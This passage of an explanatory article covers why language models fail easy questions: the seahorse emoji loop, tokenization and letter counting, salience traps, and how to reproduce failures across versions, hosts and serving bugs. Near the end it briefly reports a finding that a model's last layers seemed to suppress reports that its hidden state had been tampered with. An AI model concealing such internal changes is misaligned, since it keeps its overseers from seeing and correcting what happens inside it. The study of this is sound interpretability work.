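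That experiment measured how likely a model was to produce one exact sentence, so the probabilities were mostly tiny. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that testing has probably missed something, but too rough to certify that a model is safe from a particular failure.

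Jones and colleagues did not try the method on trivial failures, where it would face two difficulties. First, the test prompts have to resemble the prompts that users will send, and they no longer do when a new question suddenly goes viral. Second, the sample has to contain some hint of the worst cases. If a model always fails errand questions and almost never fails anything else, the forecast from a sample without an errand question will be too optimistic. Many trivial failures may be isolated in this way, like those in Humanity's First Exam that affected only one prompt in a family.

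### What ordinary suites do well

Most benchmark designers want to compare models' abilities, and easy questions are an inefficient way to do that. A tester would need about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy at the 5% significance level. Telling 40% from 50% on a hard test takes fewer than 400. Repeated runs add to the work. Kelly and colleagues had to collect and grade 58,752 answers for Humanity's First Exam.

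The published scores also measure ability fairly reliably. When Epoch AI reran GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its results for the top models did not differ significantly from those the developers reported. For GPT-5, the developer reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

Ability and reliability are also related, but only loosely. On the platinum benchmarks, larger models generally made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same company, so a model's rank on a hard test helps predict how it will handle easy questions. But OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, made only two errors in high-school mathematics, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 21. Yet o3-mini's average error rate across all the text benchmarks was about three times as high as Claude's, largely because it did badly on a reading test that includes unanswerable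 questions.

It therefore makes sense to keep the hard suites for ranking models and to maintain a separate set of easy prompts, scored by type and run at least once at default settings. The two need different retirement rules. A hard test loses its main use once the best models score about the same, but an easy test is still useful then because a new version of a model may fail questions that the old one passed. Vendrow and colleagues intend their platinum benchmarks to stay in use until models make no errors on them.

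## Finding the cause of a failure

A set of easy prompts can show that a model fails, but the wrong answers rarely show why. Researchers have proposed several causes. The model may have no way to write what the question asks for, or its tokens may hide the letters it has to count. A conspicuous detail or a famous puzzle may lead it to the wrong answer, or training may have taught it only part of a skill. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others, and several can affect the same prompt.

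### An emoji with no character behind it

The AI researcher Theia Vogel explained the seahorse replies in a 2025 post on the blog vgel.me, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* The post opens by showing the question put to GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model makes two errors in these replies. It claims that the emoji exists, and then it fails to produce it. The false claim comes before any attempt to print the emoji, because models also answered "yes" when Vogel asked for a single word. duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, a short commentary, quotes Vogel's two suggestions about where the claim comes from. The training data may include writing by many people who misremember such an emoji, or the model may generalise from the many other sea animals that have one. Neither suggestion has been tested directly.

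The second error depends on how a model chooses a token. The model processes text through a stack of layers. For each position it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and every layer adds a correction to it. After the last layer, the model compares h with an output vector w for each token:

score = w · h

This dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the lists point the same way.

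The logit lens, a technique from the post *interpreting GPT*, applies the same comparison to earlier layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula

LogitLens(hₗ) = W norm(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, norm rescales it, and W contains the output vectors of all the tokens. The result shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

Vogel applied the lens to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. In the late layers, it showed pieces of the word "seahorse" together with the opening bytes of an emoji. For a fish, the same kind of combination leads to the right character. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang, who describes the hidden state as roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final comparison then selects the closest item in the vocabulary, such as a fish emoji.

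As a toy example, suppose that the hidden state is 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji".

| Possible output | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car emoji | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The best match is missing, so the fish and the horse tie as the closest available matches. The model has to output something, and nothing in this step marks the result as only an approximate match. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Tokenizers often split an emoji into several tokens, so the substitution can also happen partway through a character.

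The loop occurs because the model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written a fish after "here is the seahorse emoji", a correction becomes likely. But the earlier "yes" is also still in the input, so the model tries the emoji again, and the same hidden state produces another neighbour. Some replies leave the loop when the repeated failures make "there isn't one" the more likely continuation.

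The seahorse emoji failure involves a gap in factual knowledge as well as in vocabulary. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, goes too far in arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct here and that the only gap is in its vocabulary. If that were right, more factual training would not help. But the correct answer is "no", which every model can write, and a model that knew there was no seahorse emoji would never start trying to write one. Gemini did answer correctly when it apparently had access to reports about the question.

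The question about football teams also shows that the loop can happen without a missing token. ChatGPT can write the name of every NFL team, yet it looped in the same way after claiming that two of them didn't end in "s". In both cases, the model starts with a false "yes" that it cannot back up. The missing character explains why a fish or a horse appears, but the false "yes" seems to matter more for the loop.

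*interpreting GPT* warns that the lens reveals only some of what is going on inside the model. Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, points out that hidden states in earlier layers may not be in the form that the final step expects. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this and gives more meaningful readings from those layers. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many later variants, describes what a lens produces as only "maybe causally relevant". To show that the "sea" part of the hidden state makes the model produce the fish, a researcher would have to remove that part and check that the fish disappears.

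For GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, the explanation remains a conjecture. Outsiders cannot read these models' hidden states, and similar replies are only indirect evidence of a similar mechanism. The developers could check, and a newer technique from Anthropic would suit the seahorse question well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find the concepts a model is about to put into words and change them to see what happens.

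### Letters hidden inside tokens

Models read tokens, so they receive the letters of a word only indirectly. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, turns "strawberry" into a single token when a space comes before it, and into "str", "aw" and "berry" when it starts a text. Neither input directly shows the model that the word contains three r's. The model must have learned this from text that spells words out or discusses their spelling.

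In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open-weight models to find glitch tokens, and their results also provide evidence about spelling. A model can copy a token without any information about its letters, but it needs that information to spell the token or count its characters. The models could copy about 119,000 tokens that they misspelled or miscounted, as would be expected if a token doesn't give the model information about its letters.

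The same tests show that tokenization is only a partial explanation. The models counted the characters of most tokens correctly, so they had learned a lot about what their tokens contain. Counting is also a separate skill, and tokenization can't explain the error when a model spells a word correctly, one letter at a time, and then reports the wrong total. ChatGPT may have made its mistake about "cranberry" because it had learned the answer for "strawberry" and not how to count letters.

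Writing out the letters removes much of the difficulty, because each letter then becomes its own token. This may be one reason GPT-6.2 Astra became much more consistent on the symbolic tasks in Humanity's First Exam when it reasoned more. Those tasks also include sorting and following rules, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

Errors on rare words are harder to diagnose. Spicker discusses reports on Reddit that chatbots denied that "ununderstandable" was a word or gave it the wrong meaning, but could not verify all of them. A tokenizer will probably split such a word into pieces, and the model will also have seen few examples of it. Either could cause the error. A tester could try other rare words with the same prefix that split differently. If the errors are unrelated to how the words are split, tokenization is an unlikely cause.

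### The pull of a familiar version

Gans's model could not easily explain why changing one word in a famous puzzle makes it difficult. McCoy and colleagues offered an explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict text will do better when the task, the input and the answer are common in text, even if the task has a fixed rule, so that frequency should not matter.

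One test used a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It tended to produce plausible sentences that were not in the message.

The same pull toward a common answer could make a model fail on an altered riddle. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of two answers are their odds before the evidence, multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. Suppose the famous answer is 1,000 times as common as the right answer in texts that look like this riddle, and the changed word favours the right answer by 100 to 1. The famous answer is still favoured by 10 to 1, because the model has used the changed word but not given it enough weight. These numbers are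 illustrative, since nobody can read such odds off a commercial model's training data.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Their paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, reports large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. Frequency still mattered, however. On the shift cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also wrote more reasoning for unlikely answers.

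Nothing comparable seems to exist for the models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues found that some of them still give the textbook answer to an altered riddle, which fits the account, but one riddle can't show how strong the effect is now.

### A conspicuous cue outweighs the goal

The car wash question doesn't resemble a famous puzzle that could suggest a wrong answer. The usual explanation for the failure is that the model gives too much weight to the short distance and too little to the need for the car. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias and built SaliTrap to study it, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible tasks that look like ordinary numerical planning problems.

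The tasks cover four kinds of impossibility:

- a tool lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water;
- the setting prevents the tool from working, such as a lighter 50 metres under water;
- the order of events or the human body rules the plan out, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain;
- an institution would reject a substitute, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment.

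Experts wrote the first tasks and a language model produced more. Other models checked that each task was impossible and naturally worded. A strong reasoning model then tried each task, and if it spotted the problem too easily, a program rewrote the task to make the problem less obvious. A correct reply must point out that the task is impossible and not supply a plan.

| Model | Refused the impossible task | Never raised the problem | Raised it but complied |
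|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

Eight of the 12 models refused fewer than 30% of the tasks. The search favoured tasks that made a model fail, so these refusal rates are probably lower than they would be for impossible requests in general. The researchers also collected no answers from people, so it isn't certain that every task is easy. The last column is the most useful for diagnosis because it shows when a model mentions the problem but still supplies a plan, which means it recognised the constraint and failed to act on it.

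Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. This figure leaves out the replies in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including such replies lowers the rate to at most 62% for GLM-5.1, and from 53.1% to at most 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. The published rates are also inconsistent. The table accounts for 99.4% of Opus 4.7's replies, but the 53.1% rate would require about another 12% in a separate category, in which the model noticed the problem only after starting on the numbers.

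To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the researchers took replies that had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and prompted those four models again in three ways. They hinted in the first prompt that the task might not be feasible, stated the problem outright in the second, and asked only about the underlying fact in the third. The second and third prompts turned more than 90% of the failures into correct answers for all four models. The hint alone did the same for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.

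Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. But they re-asked only about replies that had mentioned the problem, and those replies had already shown the knowledge. They did not test the failure that is more common for most models, in which the reply never mentions the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, the re-asked replies were about a quarter of the two kinds of failure combined. Anyone can run a better test by asking about the fact alone, in a new chat, after a reply that never mentions the problem.

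The evidence that irrelevant numbers distract models is also indirect. Models scored lower on tasks with more of these numbers, but they were different tasks and may have been harder in other ways. Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the strength of the cue within the same scenario, and accuracy rose as the cue weakened.

A strong cue and a familiar text may be much the same thing. A distance of 50 metres suggests walking because, in most writing about short trips, people walk. But a tester should try a different remedy for each, changing the distance in the car wash prompt and the whole story in a riddle.

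### A skill learned only in part

Nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a large model must take to reach a correct answer. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by training small networks on an invented task in which every step is known.

The network receives a series of boards. Each board has four weights placed in five slots, and the lower layer of the task is to find the total weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. A board is "low" if that total is 12 or less, "high" if it is 24 or more, and "neutral" otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board doesn't change it. The network has to predict the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high, which are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on.

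Tsiokos trained networks only on this prediction, then used probes to check what they had learned about the totals. A probe is a simple program that tries to read a quantity from a network's hidden state. The share of boards on which probes could read the slot 1 total rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the other four slots, which are not needed for the prediction, the share fell to 5–10%.

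The networks predicted almost perfectly on average, but this hid large errors. On the worst of the specially constructed histories, their probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the switch being on and off.

Most misread boards were close to a cutoff between categories. In a later set of three networks, 433 of 473 misread boards had slot 1 totals within one unit of a cutoff, although only 4% of all boards are that close. This is expected because any approximate method of adding will fail first where a small error changes the category. It suggests looking for failures near the threshold in tasks that have one.

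Other experiments changed one thing at a time:

- **Connection.** Some networks also learned to output the totals, but the prediction didn't receive them. Connecting the two cut misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 in three networks to 117, 43 and 39.
- **Format.** Networks that received exact totals as separate on-off signals misread at most two boards. With the same totals as plain numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
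- **Further training.** A network that computed all 1,555 test totals correctly could lose most of them after a single further training step on the prediction alone. Three networks kept 393, 5 and 518. With steps a tenth as large they kept nearly all of them, so the damage depends heavily on the settings.

A network can therefore have the right information and still fail because the information doesn't reach the decision, or reaches it in a form that is hard to use. This resembles the SaliTrap replies that mention a problem but don't account for it, though the resemblance is the only link between the two mechanisms.

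The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and each condition had three training runs. They learned one artificial task and no language. Even in these small networks, partial learning explained only some of the errors. Of 42 histories that a set of networks got badly wrong, 20 involved a misread board, three involved a fault in carrying the switch forward, and 19 had no identified cause. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. For a failure in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude, partial learning is a hypothesis to consider after simpler explanations have failed, and testers outside the company that built the model can hardly check it.

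### Diagnosing a new case

The easiest tests change only the prompt or a setting. They apply once the tester has ruled out a faulty question, a filter in the app and a glitch token. Each test should start from the original prompt and change one thing, so that the tester can attribute a success to that change.

| Change | If the error disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Respell:** put spaces between the letters of the word | The tokens probably hid the letters | The counting itself, or something else, is at fault |
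| **Rephrase:** keep the logic but change the objects, names and story | The model was probably following a famous version or a particular wording | The difficulty lies in the task, or the new story has the same cue |
| **Weaken the cue:** remove the distance, price or other tempting detail | The cue was probably outweighing the goal | The model may lack the deciding fact, or may prefer this answer regardless |
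| **Raise the reasoning effort** | The model can reach the answer but doesn't do so immediately | The model may lack a fact or a skill, or may be misreading a picture |

Respelling only makes sense for questions about letters. The tester should use an obscure word, because the model may have learned the answer for a famous one, and should separately ask the model to spell it. If the model spells the word correctly but miscounts its letters, the tokenizer did not cause the counting error.

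Rephrasing can accidentally give the answer away. GPT-5.4 correctly answered a version of the car wash question that ended "take my car", but that ending also hints that the car should come along. To test whether a model fails a river puzzle because the puzzle is famous, a tester should replace the fox, the chicken and the corn with unfamiliar objects and keep every rule, including the changed one.

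Removing a cue is better than reversing it. If the car wash moves from 50 metres to five miles away, a model may answer "drive" simply because five miles is a long walk. The distance sweeps on open-weight models produced many such right answers. If the prompt gives no distance, a correct answer is more likely to reflect the errand. The tester can also ask about the deciding fact alone, for example "Does a car have to be at the car wash to get washed?" If the model answers correctly, it has the fact but is failing to use it in the original prompt.

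Raising the reasoning effort can't alone show which cause produced a failure. Extra reasoning lets a model write out letters, detect a changed word and work through the errand, so a success is compatible with all three explanations. A failure that persists at high effort is more informative, and it is also a reason to recheck the reference answer.

Each comparison needs enough runs. If a prompt fails eight times out of ten and the changed version fails three times out of ten, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Someone who tries several changes will probably see such a difference eventually. With 30 runs of each version, the same rates would be convincing.

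The last step is to inspect an open-weight model, provided it makes the same error on the same prompt. The tester can compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers at the decisive token, then use a lens to follow them through the layers. If the right answer is probable in the middle layers but becomes less so near the end, the later layers are overriding it. In a later experiment on vgel.me, Vogel found that the last layers of a 32-billion-parameter model seemed to suppress reports that its hidden state had been tampered with. If the right answer never appears, the model may not have retrieved the fact, or the lens may be unable to read it.

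Reading a quantity from the hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it. In a version of Tsiokos's task that needed all five totals, probes could read every one. But when Tsiokos swapped the part of the hidden state that seemed to hold one total, between 188 and 436 of 1,024 swaps also changed the reading for another total, so the test could not show which totals the prediction used. A convincing intervention changes the suspected cause, leaves other readings unchanged and corrects the answer. Even that would explain the failure only in the model tested, because a closed model can give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

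## Reproducing a failure across versions and settings

To diagnose a failure, or check someone else's report of one, an investigator first has to reproduce it. A chat assistant asked the same question on Monday and Tuesday may first recommend walking to the car wash and then recommend driving. The model may have sampled a different answer by chance, the app may have handled the question differently, the developer may have changed the model, or another company's servers may have run it.

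### Chance, even at temperature zero

Ordinary sampling can produce both answers. Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding the first sum wipes out the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical, although many people think parallel processing makes results vary because a chip's cores finish, and so add the numbers, in a random order.

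Servers group requests from different users to save time, and the number of requests processed together is called the batch size. The software adds numbers in a different order for small and large batches, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different token scores if the server was busier the second time. This changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied.

The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were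 identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The lab did not measure how often such a split turns a right answer into a wrong one. A long chain of reasoning has more chances for a split than a one-word answer.

Testers who run an open model themselves can remove this source of variation, but the model will run more slowly. In the lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open models, built on the lab's method.

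The same prompt can produce different responses when repeated on a commercial service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tested up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, on 131 commercial endpoints, each being one model as offered by one provider. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words across its three runs.

Temperature zero also exaggerates small preferences, as the low temperature in the Alice experiment probably did. If "walk" scores only slightly higher than "drive", a model may answer "walk" ten times out of ten at temperature zero, even though ordinary users see that answer only about half the time.

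### Routing, hidden instructions and web search

Developers configure chat apps in ways that users cannot see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about changes after release. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Only Mistral listed its chatbot's updates in its changelog for programmers. None of the nine disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request.

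If an app chooses automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model, it can send the same question to different models on different runs. This could easily reverse the result, since GPT-5.5 failed the car wash question with thinking off and passed with it on. Testers should select the mode themselves where the app allows it. If the app has only an automatic mode, testers can report how often the product fails, but not which model failed.

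The system prompt can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Memory can affect a rerun too, because a note about an earlier conversation may tell the model that the user is interested in trick questions.

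Web search causes a different problem, because an assistant can find the correct answer in reports of the failure. According to heise, Gemini and Meta AI had information about the blog post on the seahorse failure when they answered correctly. They probably got it from a live search rather than from training, because the discussion was recent, but the article does not confirm this. An assistant could therefore fail before the post appeared and pass afterwards with the same model. To test the model's own knowledge, a tester has to turn search off or ask about a missing emoji that nobody has written about.

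### Updates behind an unchanged name

Using the API avoids most of these problems, but the model's name may still not refer to a fixed version. Many names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to.

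An undated model name can refer to a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Anthropic has named snapshots this way since the Claude 4.6 generation, so a tester has to check the provider's documentation. Even then, the tester has to trust the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate comes closest. It identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's files that changes if they do.

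Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to changes between versions with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

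The drop in programming scores came from a change of format. The June version put its code between marks that a chat window uses for display, and the testing site could not run text containing them. After the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the time and the March version still passed 52%. If anything, GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems, but it no longer followed the instruction to write only code.

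*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that the study's test on prime numbers, as first published, included only primes. In the newsletter's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. Because the original test included only primes, a change in the model's default guess looked like a large loss of ability.

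Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the scores above come from this balanced set, so the March version could not have scored 84% by always guessing "prime". This is compatible with the newsletter's result because the newsletter excluded composites with a factor below 30. More than 80% of composites in the study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version evidently recognised many of these. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite.

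The June version had also stopped showing its reasoning. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. A tester who sees a similar drop today should check whether the new version reasons less by default before concluding it has lost a skill.

### Monitoring for silent changes

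Chen and colleagues compared snapshots with different names, while Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in models whose names stayed the same. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025, requesting one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts far larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

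Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 7% chance of at least one change in a month. The rate varied widely between providers. At Fireworks, which hosts open models, the monthly chance was about one in six. OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, though their true rate could still be up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

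The providers did not confirm any of these changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and a change it detects may not affect a given answer. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

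*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, partly by the same researchers, avoids that requirement. It uses prompts that produce two or more different first words at temperature zero, which indicates that the top tokens are almost tied. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one word appears. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

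A tester can check whether a model or its settings have changed by rerunning a few prompts whose answers normally vary. Suppose five prompts each produce either of two words with equal probability, and the tester runs each one three times. If nothing has changed, the chance that each prompt gives the same word in all three of its runs is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. If this happens, the tester should rerun the failure before comparing new results with old ones.

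### Faults in serving the model

A fault in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share of requests affected was about 0.8% from 5 August and rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic. The second bug, from 25 August, gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai characters. The third, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

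The misrouting made failures especially hard to reproduce, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One tester could get ten bad answers in a row while another got ten good ones, and each would think the result was reliable. Calling the model through a different company could also have changed the result, because the second fault did not affect other platforms.

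Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. The company says these bugs were the only cause and that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day. It has since added checks for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

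Testers can compare the dates of their runs with a provider's incident log, but should check it again some weeks later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log for these faults, did not announce until 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, that the company had found the causes.

### The same open model on different hosts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one, and its results can differ greatly between them. The Decoder reports a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6 answered graduate-level science questions through 15 providers. It scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the choice of provider as one reason two published scores for a model may not be comparable.

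Artificial Analysis (2026) began measuring these differences in August by comparing each host with a deployment of the official weights that it runs itself. It names several causes: hosts write their own low-level software, tune their systems for speed, sometimes ship bugs, and quantize the weights. Quantizing means storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes them less exact.

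*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six endpoints it classed as quantized scored 9 points lower on average than the other 13. This supports quantization as a cause, but the paper is not fully reliable. Its summary gives the gap between the highest and lowest AIME scores as 12.5 points instead of 9.5. It also classes Groq's endpoint as full precision, although Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for this model. Willison argues that knowing the quantization isn't enough to predict how a hosted model will perform.

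Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that context length, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, varies between hosts. Context length hardly matters for a one-line riddle, but too low a limit on output could cut off a reasoning model before it answers. Even closed models can differ between hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

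These comparisons mostly used difficult questions, so they don't show how often changing the host changes the answer to an easy one. Gao and colleagues report that mathematics and programming tests detected the effect of quantization, but a quick test of general knowledge did not. It is safest to treat each host as a separate product until the failure has appeared on at least two.

Some developers publish reference results that help identify a faulty host. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a checking tool for Kimi models and gives the exact settings with each score. On AIME 2025, for example, the developer's own API scored 98.4% at a temperature of 1.0 with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. If a host scores far below the reference under the same settings, its answers are poor evidence about the model.

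### A protocol for rerunning a failure

The steps below apply to a single prompt and are designed to separate the causes described above.

1. **Repeat the original conditions first.** If the failure came from an app, use that app, mode and language before moving to the API.
2. **Fix the version.** Call a dated snapshot or another name that the provider documents as fixed, and save the model name that comes back with each response. For an open model, also fix the host.
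3. **Set everything explicitly.** This includes the temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt and maximum reply length. Turn off search, memory and other tools.
4. **Send the exact text from a file**, in a new conversation each time. Retyping can alter a space or a quotation mark, and with it the tokens.
5. **Choose the number of runs in advance** and spread them over at least two days, so that one faulty server or busy hour cannot determine the result.
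6. **Mix in control prompts.** Use one easy question that the model has always answered correctly and one matched version of the failing prompt, such as the gift card errand.
7. **Save the complete raw responses**, with the time of each run and any refusals or error messages.

If the failure appears in the app but not through the API, the tester can add the app's features to the API requests one at a time, starting with the system prompt, if it is known, and then search. If the simple control question starts failing on the same day as the main prompt, the likely cause is a serving fault or a mistake in the test program, and the tester should wait and rerun both prompts.

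Abraham and Bucknall point out that fixing the temperature or random seed can reduce variation within one snapshot but cannot guarantee that the provider will keep serving that snapshot. The provider's terms of service are also worth reading before a large test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, mostly through broad clauses about competing products that may or may not apply to a tester.

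### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version of a model answered the car wash question correctly in seven runs out of ten, and the new version in ten out of ten. Two equally good models can easily produce this split by chance, so it is weak evidence that the new version is better. The 21% given earlier comes from Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small samples.

The test is based on the assumption that the version makes no difference, so any three of the 20 runs are equally likely to be the failures. There are C(20, 3) = 1,140 ways to choose three runs, and in C(10, 3) = 120 of them all three belong to the old version, which gives a probability of 10.5%. Three failures in the new version and none in the old would be just as likely and equally strong evidence of a difference, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.21, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

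| Runs per version | Old version correct | New version correct | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 21 | 30 | 0.002 |

The versions could still differ in quality despite a p-value of 0.21. If the old version's true success rate were 70% and the new version never failed, ten runs of each would give a significant result only 15% of the time. With 21 runs of each, the chance rises to 80%. Testers should run both versions on the same days, alternating between them, because if they compare new runs with someone's old log, any other difference between the two tests could also affect the result.

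When there are many prompts, comparing the answers one by one is better than comparing only the averages. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about four percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed, with new errors replacing some old ones.

Some answers will change even between two runs of the same version, so the tester needs to measure that too. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8% of its answers differed, and when they ran the June version twice, 7.0% did. Between the two versions, 27% differed, far more than chance variation could explain.

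### After a version is withdrawn

Providers eventually retire their models, and then nobody can repeat the original test. In 2023, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months. Another host may keep a model longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A rerun on Bedrock between those dates would have been useful evidence, though differences between the hosts could have affected the result.

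Open-weight models are easier to preserve. A tester who saves the weights and software can repeat the exact calculation years later and add new control prompts. But if the original failure happened on a commercial host, a success on the tester's own machine may only mean that the host had a fault.

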